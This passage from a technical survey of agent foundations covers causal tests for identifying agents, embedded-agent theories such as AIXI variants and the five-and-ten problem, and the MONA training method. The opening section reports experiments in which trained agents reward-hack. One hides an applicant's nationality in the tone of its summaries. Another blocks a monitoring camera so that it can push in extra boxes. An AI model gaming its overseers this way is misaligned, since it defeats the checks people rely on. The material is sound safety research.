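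The loan setting also shows why approval must not depend on results. In another experiment, the researchers approved each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, even though its training was still short-sighted.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid where the agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural networks trained on this task. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also corrected an agent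 that started training with a strategy of always blocking the camera, so it does more than steer exploration away from the hack.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming setting, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method also rules out good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

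The grid results also relied on unusually good approval, which the researchers calculated from a strategy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers trained on examples. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided the hack simply because it had not learned to do much.

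## Finding a mouse's decisions and goals by causal experiment

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their decision function if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The definition is based on experiments in which someone changes how the world works and checks whether a system's decision function changes too. Breaking the lever was an experiment of this kind, and it distinguished two level-crossing keepers who had always behaved alike. The models described so far start with a known agent and a known utility function, whereas here an experimenter starts with a list of variables and tries to find out which are decisions and which are utilities.

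The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. A firm charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring the most profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

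The rock is a problem for definitions that consider only what a system actually does. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may count the rock as an agent, since it does exactly what a pipe-blocker should. The proposal also has trouble with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice. Such a system can adapt, unlike the rock, but the description of its behaviour is already too short for an objective to shorten it.

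### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and gets a utility of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 if it doesn't (U). The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chances of finding it are

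Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should go right, but different ice or a different place for the cheese can reverse this.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
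| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each of the three variables has a mechanism variable. X̃ represents how slippery the ice is, Ũ represents where the cheese tends to be, and D̃ is the mouse's decision function. The mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so D̃ is either "go left" or "go right". The second row of the table shows that a change in Ũ can change D̃, and the third row shows the same for X̃. The graph therefore needs two arrows between mechanisms, Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃. A single experiment isn't enough to find them. In the last row, changing Ũ from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the best choice unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only that change would miss Ũ → D̃.

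The mouse's choice leads to its position and then to the cheese, but these arrows run the other way, from the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice back to the mechanism for the choice. Kenton and colleagues note that this matches an earlier suggestion by Garrabrant that agents are ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

### Giving the mouse time to learn

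An experimenter who moves the cheese must also give the mouse a chance to find out that it has moved. The mouse can adapt its policy to a pre-policy intervention but not to a post-policy one. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction concrete by having the mouse repeat the same task many times and assuming that it can learn only from earlier trials.

Suppose the mouse has settled on going right, and the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left for one trial. The mouse still tries to go right, so it finds the cheese only if it slips, which happens 25 per cent of the time. Because the mouse has already fixed its decision function, this intervention doesn't show whether it would adapt. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in every trial, including those in which the mouse is learning, the mouse will learn to go left and find the cheese 75 per cent of the time. To measure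 the mouse's response, the experimenter watches many trials after it has stopped learning, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

### What the mouse values for itself

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Its position matters to it only as a way of getting there. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by labelling some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

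- Ṽ still responds to W̃ in some experiment where the variables directly downstream of W ignore it.
- Ṽ never responds to W̃ when the variables directly downstream of V ignore V.

The first test checks that W matters for its own sake rather than for its effects. The second checks that V adapts because of its effects. To run either test, the experimenter has to disconnect the downstream variables by changing their mechanisms, so that an agent can learn that the connection is gone.

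To apply the first test to the arrow from the ice, X̃ → D̃, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by tossing a coin after each trial and feeding the mouse if the coin lands heads. The mouse now has no reason to care where it ends up, so it stops adapting to the ice and the arrow fails. If the mouse liked the right-hand square for its own sake, it would keep adapting and the arrow would pass.

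The arrow from the cheese, Ũ → D̃, passes the first test without any rewiring, because nothing in the graph is downstream of U. For the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, perhaps by placing the mouse on a random square. Going left and going right are now equally good wherever the cheese is, so the mouse has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The arrow therefore passes both tests, which makes it a terminal edge.

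### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 produces a causal graph with its terminal edges marked:

1. For each ordered pair of variables, including mechanism variables, hold all the other variables fixed and vary the first. If the second one's probabilities change, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Check that every ordinary variable has an arrow from exactly one mechanism variable, and that no arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism variable. If either check fails, stop and report an error.
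3. Put each arrow between mechanism variables through the two tests, and mark those that pass both as terminal edges.

The mouse example has six variables and therefore thirty ordered pairs. Algorithm 1 finds seven arrows: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism variable to its own variable, X̃ → D̃, and Ũ → D̃. Only Ũ → D̃ is a terminal edge.

Algorithm 2 uses these results to sort the variables:

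1. For every terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility.
2. Label every other ordinary variable a chance variable.
3. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them.

It labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable. If a system contains no agents, there are no terminal edges, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

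The algorithm's running time may grow exponentially with the number of variables, because for each pair it may have to try every combination of values of the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 2⁸ = 256 combinations for each, and every additional variable doubles the number of combinations. In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper, Kenton said the running time probably grows with the square of the number of variables, but that is true only of the number of pairs. Kenton suggests merging variables when the algorithm would take too long.

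### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together return the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from its decisions to its utilities join them into a single group, which shares no member with another agent's group.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given the other agents' decision functions.
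3. Agents rank decision functions in a fixed order to break ties, so they never switch between equally good ones for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues think that the first assumption excludes some interesting cases and that the others are more benign. In one excluded case, a robot helps a person and has the same utility function, but only the person knows what that function rewards. Algorithm 1 produces the correct causal graph, but Algorithm 2 treats the person and the robot as one agent because their decisions share a utility.

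Opponents can also share a variable. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible to exist and another that wants as few. If the graph contained a single node for the number of bicycles, Algorithm 2 would find terminal edges from its mechanism to both agents' decisions and would count them as one agent. Giving each agent its own utility node doesn't solve the problem, because the two nodes would be logically connected and an experimenter could not change one while holding the other fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as another variable.

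The first assumption also fails when one agent's action affects a second agent's utility but not its own, while the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can still influence its own utility through its decision function, because the second agent adapts to that function. But under the second assumption, each agent takes the others' decision functions as given, so the first agent ignores this influence. Algorithm 2 then labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables. An agent that chose its decision function for the function's effect on others, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, would violate the second assumption.

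The other assumptions are also more demanding than they look. The fifth requires complete control over every variable, which is plausible in a computer simulation but not where the variables include people's opinions. The second requires perfect optimisation. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.45, so that the mouse has a 0.525 chance of getting it by going left and a 0.475 chance by going right. A mouse that ignores differences smaller than 0.1 may carry on going right, though a larger change in the position of the cheese would still make it switch. Imperfect optimisation therefore doesn't always make the algorithms give wrong answers, but it removes the guarantee that their answers are right. Hammond and colleagues show how to represent an imperfect optimiser by allowing it any decision function whose expected utility is close enough to the best.

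A mouse that acts from habit is a harder case. Suppose a mouse has learned to head for whichever side usually has the cheese, and keeps doing so even when the experimenter always picks the mouse up and places it on a random square. The mouse still responds to the position of the cheese, although its choice no longer has any effect. This violates the third assumption and fails the second test. One such response is enough for Algorithm 1 to remove the label from Ũ → D̃, so the mouse's choice would no longer count as a decision, even though the mouse pursues cheese well under normal conditions.

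Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions that are far easier to meet in practice. Under these conditions, Algorithm 2 will find a particular decision, but it may also wrongly label other variables as decisions. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path from the decision to that utility, and the included variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best choice, and the agent must be able to respond to those changes.

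### An actor and its critic

The algorithms can correct diagrams that researchers would otherwise draw by intuition. One example is a diagram of the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, in which a critic estimates the reward each action will bring and an actor uses these estimates to choose an action. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the actor's action A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic outputs a list of estimates, Q. The actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the action it takes. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that estimate equals the reward.

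Suppose the first action brings a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 5. A well-trained critic estimates 3 and 5, and the actor takes the second action. If an experimenter swaps the two actions' effects on the state, the critic learns to estimate 5 and 3, and the actor switches to the first action. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's estimates at 3 and 5, the actor keeps taking the second action, even though it now brings only 3. The critic's decision function therefore responds directly to how the state behaves, and the actor's responds only through the critic, so Algorithm 1 draws an arrow S̃ → Q̃ but no arrow S̃ → Ã.

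It also finds two terminal edges, Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents.

Kenton and colleagues compare this with a diagram that seems just as natural, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. Researchers often use such diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. For a single agent, they normally look for variables on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The critic's estimates affect its utility only through Y, so neither the state nor the reward is on such a path, which implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. In practice, the system as a whole clearly does steer the state towards higher rewards. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this example in 2019 as a reason to doubt the method.

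The method for a single agent doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, so it gives no answer here. Kenton and colleagues say that a method for capturing the combined influence of the actor and critic still needs to be developed. They also suggest a simpler diagram without the critic, in which a single agent chooses an action to get a high reward. This diagram shows the expected incentive to influence the state, but they don't prove that the simplification is legitimate.

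Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent one. A simple model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if interventions on the detailed model's mechanisms have the same effects, after translation, as the corresponding interventions on the simple model. They prove a strong version, which also requires every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms to have a counterpart in the detailed model. The agent in the one-agent diagram maximises the true reward, which neither the actor nor the critic does. The actor-critic system therefore counts as two agents or one, depending on how much detail the model includes.

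This freedom to redescribe a system could make agency too easy to find. Even the rock maximises a utility function that is always 0, since every possible size scores the same. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by calling an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also prove that a simple, higher-level model can't contain a non-trivial agent if none of the underlying parts ever adapts, as in a pile of rocks. The proof assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction and keeps every detail of what the supposed agent observes.

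They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much each country should pollute. They tested whether one could predict the effects of changing citizens' preferences by treating each country as a single agent. Errors are for all five countries together, and the baseline prediction is that the change has no effect.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error |
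|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behaved much like agents when they decided by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, which comes from auction theory, or by median vote. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as an agent gave worse predictions than assuming that nothing would change. Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not claim that the simulation is realistic.

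### One diagram of a recommender system

A system that recommends content may learn to push people towards extreme views, because such people are more predictable and easier to find clickable content for. In 2021 Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Their diagram contains the user's initial opinion H₁, the model M of that opinion, the recommended content D, the user's later opinion H₂ and the predicted clicks U. The later opinion has no effect on the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the system has no incentive to change it.

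Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this conclusion depends on how the designer obtains the predictions. In practice, designers often fit the model to records of what users clicked on in the past. Suppose people began to react differently to what they see, so that heated articles made them angrier and more likely to click on similar ones. The records would change, the model would learn the new pattern, and heated articles would earn a higher predicted number of clicks. The recommender would then learn to show more of them. In the graph, this is a path between mechanisms:

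H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃

The system adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions, so by Kenton and colleagues' standard it influences those opinions in a goal-directed way. If the designer instead calculates the predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how opinions change, there is no arrow from H̃₂ to Ũ and the original conclusion holds. Both systems have the same diagram of ordinary variables, so nobody can tell from that diagram which one is safe.

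In this example, the second test for terminal edges keeps the algorithm from wrongly labelling the predicted clicks as a decision. The mechanism Ũ responds to H̃₂, but it would do so even if nothing depended on the predicted clicks, because the designer refits the model to new data. The arrow H̃₂ → Ũ therefore fails the test.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the case that, in general, analysing incentives from a diagram of ordinary variables is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision function has an incoming arrow from another mechanism. They say this is often a reasonable assumption, but it is easy to overlook, as Everitt's own earlier paper shows. The result cast doubt on several other analyses that relied on the same method.

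### Changes that only some agents know about

The mouse was the only agent in its experiment, so it either had a chance to adapt to a change or didn't. When there are several agents, some may know about a change while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives an example in which a worker has received another job offer, the firm she is applying to has a new hiring quota, and neither knows about the other's change.

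In their theory, each agent can know about any subset of the changes. They prove that one can build every intervention from four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an ordinary variable and removing one. One can then order these operations so that each agent, at some point in the sequence, faces exactly the situation it knows about. The agent chooses its decision function at that point and can't adapt to later changes. The two extremes are pre-policy interventions, which every agent knows about, and post-policy interventions, which no agent knows about.

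They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Someone now changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Bob still sees defecting as his best choice. Alice sees two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between them at random, the expected total is

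0.5 × (5 + 0) + 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 4.5 years

Before the change it was 4 years. A more generous rule has made the prisoners worse off because only one of them knew about it.

The new rule changed Bob's utility as well as Alice's, but Bob hadn't heard about it, so his decision function couldn't respond. If someone trying to discover agents by experiment wrongly believed that he knew about the rule, they might conclude that he doesn't care how long he spends in prison.

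Mishra and colleagues also use interventions on mechanisms to represent commitment. In one of their games, a leader and a follower each choose between two actions. One of the leader's actions is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and if the leader takes it, the follower's best reply gives the leader a payoff of 2. If the leader commits to the other action in advance, the follower changes its reply and the leader gets 3. In the graph, the commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision function. This intervention has effects that changing only the leader's action would not have. Kenton and colleagues' second assumption excludes agents that seek such advantages.

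### What the experimenter has to know first

If their assumptions hold, the algorithms identify which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which decisions go with which utilities. They represent what an agent values as variables in the graph, and they treat the decision function as what the agent adapts. But they need a list of variables to start from, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables are included. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to agency in general.

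The experimenter must also know which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond and colleagues' paper, raised this objection in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, pointing out that nothing in a physical system is labelled as a decision function. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is one, and how accurate an ant's expectations about a coming battle would have to be to count as a representation of what its fighting will achieve. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers and concludes that there is still no full procedure for identifying agents. On this view, the definition is useful mainly for showing how difficult the task is.

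Everitt replied that repetition can supply the missing distinction, using an example from the paper's appendix. A gambler repeatedly chooses an arm X of a slot machine and receives a reward U. The gambler's decision function in the second round depends on what happened in the first, and the first reward depended on the machine's odds. With numbers for the rounds, this gives the path

Ũ₁ → U₁ → X̃₂

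Leaving the events of the first round out of the graph turns the path into a direct arrow from Ũ₁ to X̃₂. Merging the two rounds' copies of each mechanism variable then gives Ũ → X̃, as in the mouse example. The experimenter only has to know what happens in each round, and doesn't need to find a representation of the machine inside the gambler's head.

This answer works well for systems that face the same situation many times and learn from it, but less well for Carey's reflex, which doesn't change from one occasion to the next. Everitt replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. This attributes the adaptation to evolution rather than to the person, just as one can attribute a thermostat's adaptation to its designer. Everitt adds that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms in practice, since the work is mainly meant to clarify how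 concepts such as influence, incentive and agency are related. The recommender example supports this, because Kenton and colleagues found the ambiguity by thinking through an experiment without having to run it.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) groups Kenton and colleagues' definition with others that model agents from the outside, and raises a different objection, arguing that predicting what a system does doesn't explain the mechanism by which it begins an act. The tests go further than prediction, since they require the decision function to change when someone intervenes on the world, and a system that merely looks purposeful would fail them. But the objection is right that the graph represents the whole decision function as a single node, so a mouse that works out the odds and a mouse that learns by trial and error to go where the cheese is would have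 the same diagram.

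## Agents computed by the environment they act on

A mouse's brain obeys the same physics as the ice and the cheese, so the world the mouse acts on also computes the mouse's choices. AIXI, by contrast, computes its choices outside its environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring, who also devised the delusion box, define the best agent for a world that can edit, run and destroy it. Their definition has two steps.

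### A program the environment can rewrite

In the first step, the environment holds the agent's program and memory and can change both. A separate machine still runs the program and returns the result immediately. At each moment, the current program πₜ outputs a proposed successor π′ₜ, and the environment sets the actual successor πₜ₊₁, which may differ.

This arrangement needs no separate channels for actions and observations, because the action is part of the program the agent proposes and the observation is part of the program the environment returns. Suppose the level-crossing keeper is a robot whose program contains the lines "barrier: raised" and "last bell: none". To lower the barrier, the robot proposes a program in which the first line is "barrier: lowered", and the machinery of the crossing reads that line. When the bell rings, the environment changes the second line.

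Let h be the sequence of programs and proposals so far, and let h′ be the same sequence with π′ₜ and πₜ₊₁ added. The value of the program πₜ is then

V(πₜ, h) = Σ{π′ₜ} πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ{πₜ₊₁} ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h π′ₜ) · [γₜ · u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

The first sum averages over the proposals the program might make, and the second over the environment's possible replies.

An agent of this kind can predict changes to itself, such as engineers giving it new sensors, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. But unlike AIXI, it can also be penalised for the code it runs. For every such agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. Therefore no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

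### A program the environment runs

In the second step, Orseau and Ring remove the separate machine, so the environment runs the agent's program as well as storing it. What the program will propose becomes one more fact about the environment for ρ to predict. The two sums merge into one:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- πₜ is the string of bits in the agent's part of the environment at step t.
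- ρ gives the probability of each such string, given all the earlier ones. It represents the designer's beliefs about how the universe works.
- u assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the sequence so far.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights of all the steps add up to 1.
- V, on the right, is the value of everything after step t.

AIXI's equation alternates between averages and maxima, but this one contains only averages. The single maximum comes before the first step:

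π* = argmax V(π₁), taken over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

Without the limit l on its length, the best first program might be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only at the start, and the program may grow later if the environment has room. The definition needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

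### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is either live or dead. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and one pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart is intact and 0 once something destroys it. The main danger is gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and may hit the heart.

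Suppose a designer has two candidate squares and gives the steps weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A bare heart has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each step, and a heart with some defence against gliders has a 90 per cent chance. Their values are

Bare heart: 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.5² + 1/8 × 0.5³ + … = 0.33

Defended heart: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.9² + 1/8 × 0.9³ + … = 0.82

The designer therefore picks the defended heart. As in Russell and Subramanian's account, no part of the chosen program has to represent the utility function. The pattern might defend itself by detecting gliders and moving out of their way, which could require it to learn about its surroundings.

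The border between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear soon after the start. The heart can drift away from its original cells, and the designer can let πₜ cover the entire grid after the first step. Utility could then be the number of live cells anywhere on the grid, so the utility domain can be any part of the environment's history, even a part unrelated to the agent.

### Who is left to choose

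The choice is now between initial programs. Everything the agent later "decides" results from the environment applying its rule to some cells in the grid, so Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, exercise genuine choice. Russell and Subramanian's designer also maximises over programs, but the resulting agent still has its own machine and separate inputs and outputs.

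They add that the programmers are part of the environment too. This makes their conclusion unstable, because if being computed by the environment means that the agent doesn't really choose, then the programmers don't either, and nobody inside the universe does the maximising. Demski and Garrabrant object on similar grounds that the theory defines intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer, who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent can't step outside the universe to do this, so on this view the theory moves the Cartesian boundary from the agent to its designer.

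Wyeth and Hutter (2025) object in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the theory assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, though they accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. The Game of Life supports their objection, because a block of four live cells never changes if nothing hits it. A heart of that shape in a quiet part of the grid would therefore get the highest possible score without perceiving or planning anything. Whether the best pattern is intelligent depends entirely on ρ and u, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe. They also concede that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, which may be a step backward for narrow AI.

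### Five dollars or ten

An agent inside the environment might instead try to work out what would happen if it took each option. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can fail even when the agent cares only about money and is choosing between $5 and $10.

Suppose an evidential agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $5. This is the probability that it takes the $5 and the outcome occurs, divided by the probability that it takes the $5. Both are 0, so the result is undefined and the agent has no value to compare with $10.

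An agent that reasons by proof can do worse and actually take the $5. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the universe is a short program that pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent knows both programs and spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since the $5 seems to need a proof of something false. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and consider what would happen if S had a proof:

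1. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The universe would pay $5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent would not take the $10. Since a false statement implies everything, the second half of S would be true as well.

So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", one can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, because taking the $5 makes S true.

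The agent could look at short proofs first and act on the first one it finds. It would then take the $10 in this universe, because it is easy to prove that each option pays its face value. But if the universe's program is complicated, the shortest proof may be a misleading one like the proof of S, which doesn't need to trace what the universe does.

Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its own action, perhaps because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If it goes left only for this reason, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the right-hand path.

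The agent could also gather real evidence by occasionally taking a random action at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant think this helps in many cases but not all. They imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. Stealing may be profitable when it is rare and random, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. But an agent that routinely steals won't get the job. The agent can't learn this from random trials, because they measure the effects of an action and the interviewer responds to the agent's decision function.

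A designer outside the universe doesn't have this difficulty, because they can try different programs in it and see that a program returning 10 gets $10. Orseau and Ring's definition makes this comparison. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the designer has already solved most of the problem by dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole. People who are sure they will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but they still take the $10, and nobody has fully explained how they do this.

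### AIXI as part of what AIXI predicts

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have the programs it uses as hypotheses produce its actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two buttons and two equally probable hypotheses. Under the first, it presses the left button 90 per cent of the time and gets a reward of 1 whichever button it presses. Under the second, it presses left 10 per cent of the time and always gets 0. Ordinary AIXI is indifferent between the buttons, since both have an expected reward of 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, while pressing right lowers it to 0.1. It therefore presses left, as an evidential agent would,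 although its choice of button has no effect on the reward.

Wyeth and Hutter prove one negative and one positive result about what joint AIXI can learn. The negative result uses a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI does not reliably learn this rule. The probability it assigns to the entire run of rewards falls towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above some fixed positive number. Joint AIXI does worse because its hypotheses must also predict the actions, so a program with the right rule for rewards can lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

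AIXI's beliefs allow the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to less than 1. The positive result concerns a version of joint AIXI that rescales them at every step to add up to 1. This version learns any deterministic environment that doesn't stop, and its predictions approach certainty whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

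In both theorems, the actions may come from an adversary. No program can compute the sequence in the negative result, and joint AIXI might never produce it when choosing for itself. It is therefore still unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that predicts as joint AIXI does within each hypothesis, but reweights the hypotheses only in response to observations and rewards. Its prior gives some weight to everything ordinary AIXI considers, so the negative result does not apply to it.

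### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Joint AIXI has difficulty because none of its hypotheses describes its own behaviour. Every hypothesis is a program that a computer can run, and no computer can run Joint AIXI itself. If the true world is among an agent's hypotheses, its beliefs have what game theorists call a grain of truth, and its predictions become accurate in the long run.

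Adding the missing hypothesis is not enough to get a grain of truth. Suppose two agents predict each other, and the second agent's list of hypotheses doesn't include the first agent's decision function. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best decision function, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that function to the first agent's list changes the first agent's decision function, which may then be missing from the second agent's list, and so on.

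In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution using reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program can consult the same oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can consistently answer every question about whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, even when the program consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction by tossing a coin when the probability is exactly p. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be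 wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. If the oracle tosses a coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are acceptable.

A version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this approach as excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

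Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own decision function as well as its environment. It optimizes only its next action. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Its predictions of itself improve as it observes its own choices. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions it ends up acting like AIXI.

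But an agent that relies on predictions of its own actions can get stuck with a worse plan. Suppose it can stay put for a reward of 1 or open a door to a room that holds a reward of 10. If it wrongly predicts that it would walk away after opening the door, it never opens the door and never learns that it would have gone in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that failures of this kind can occur for Self-AIXI and for similar agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead. Some environments and some choices of the universal machine that determines the prior together keep the agent from the best plan permanently, even though its hypotheses include the truth.

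### Agents uncertain about which universe they are in

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The embedded Bayesian agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) combine them. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. After taking an action a, the agent changes the weight of each universe λ according to Bayes' rule:

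new weight of λ = old weight × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here h is the history, λ(a | h) is the probability of action a in universe λ given that history, and ρ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over all universes. The agent then does the same with the observation and reward it receives.

The average ρ has two parts. The self-model, ρ(a | h), predicts the agent's next action, and the environment model, ρ(e | h, a), predicts what the agent will receive if it takes that action. The ideal agent chooses the decision function with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. It doesn't use the self-model for planning, but versions that look only a few steps ahead use it to predict what they will do after those steps.

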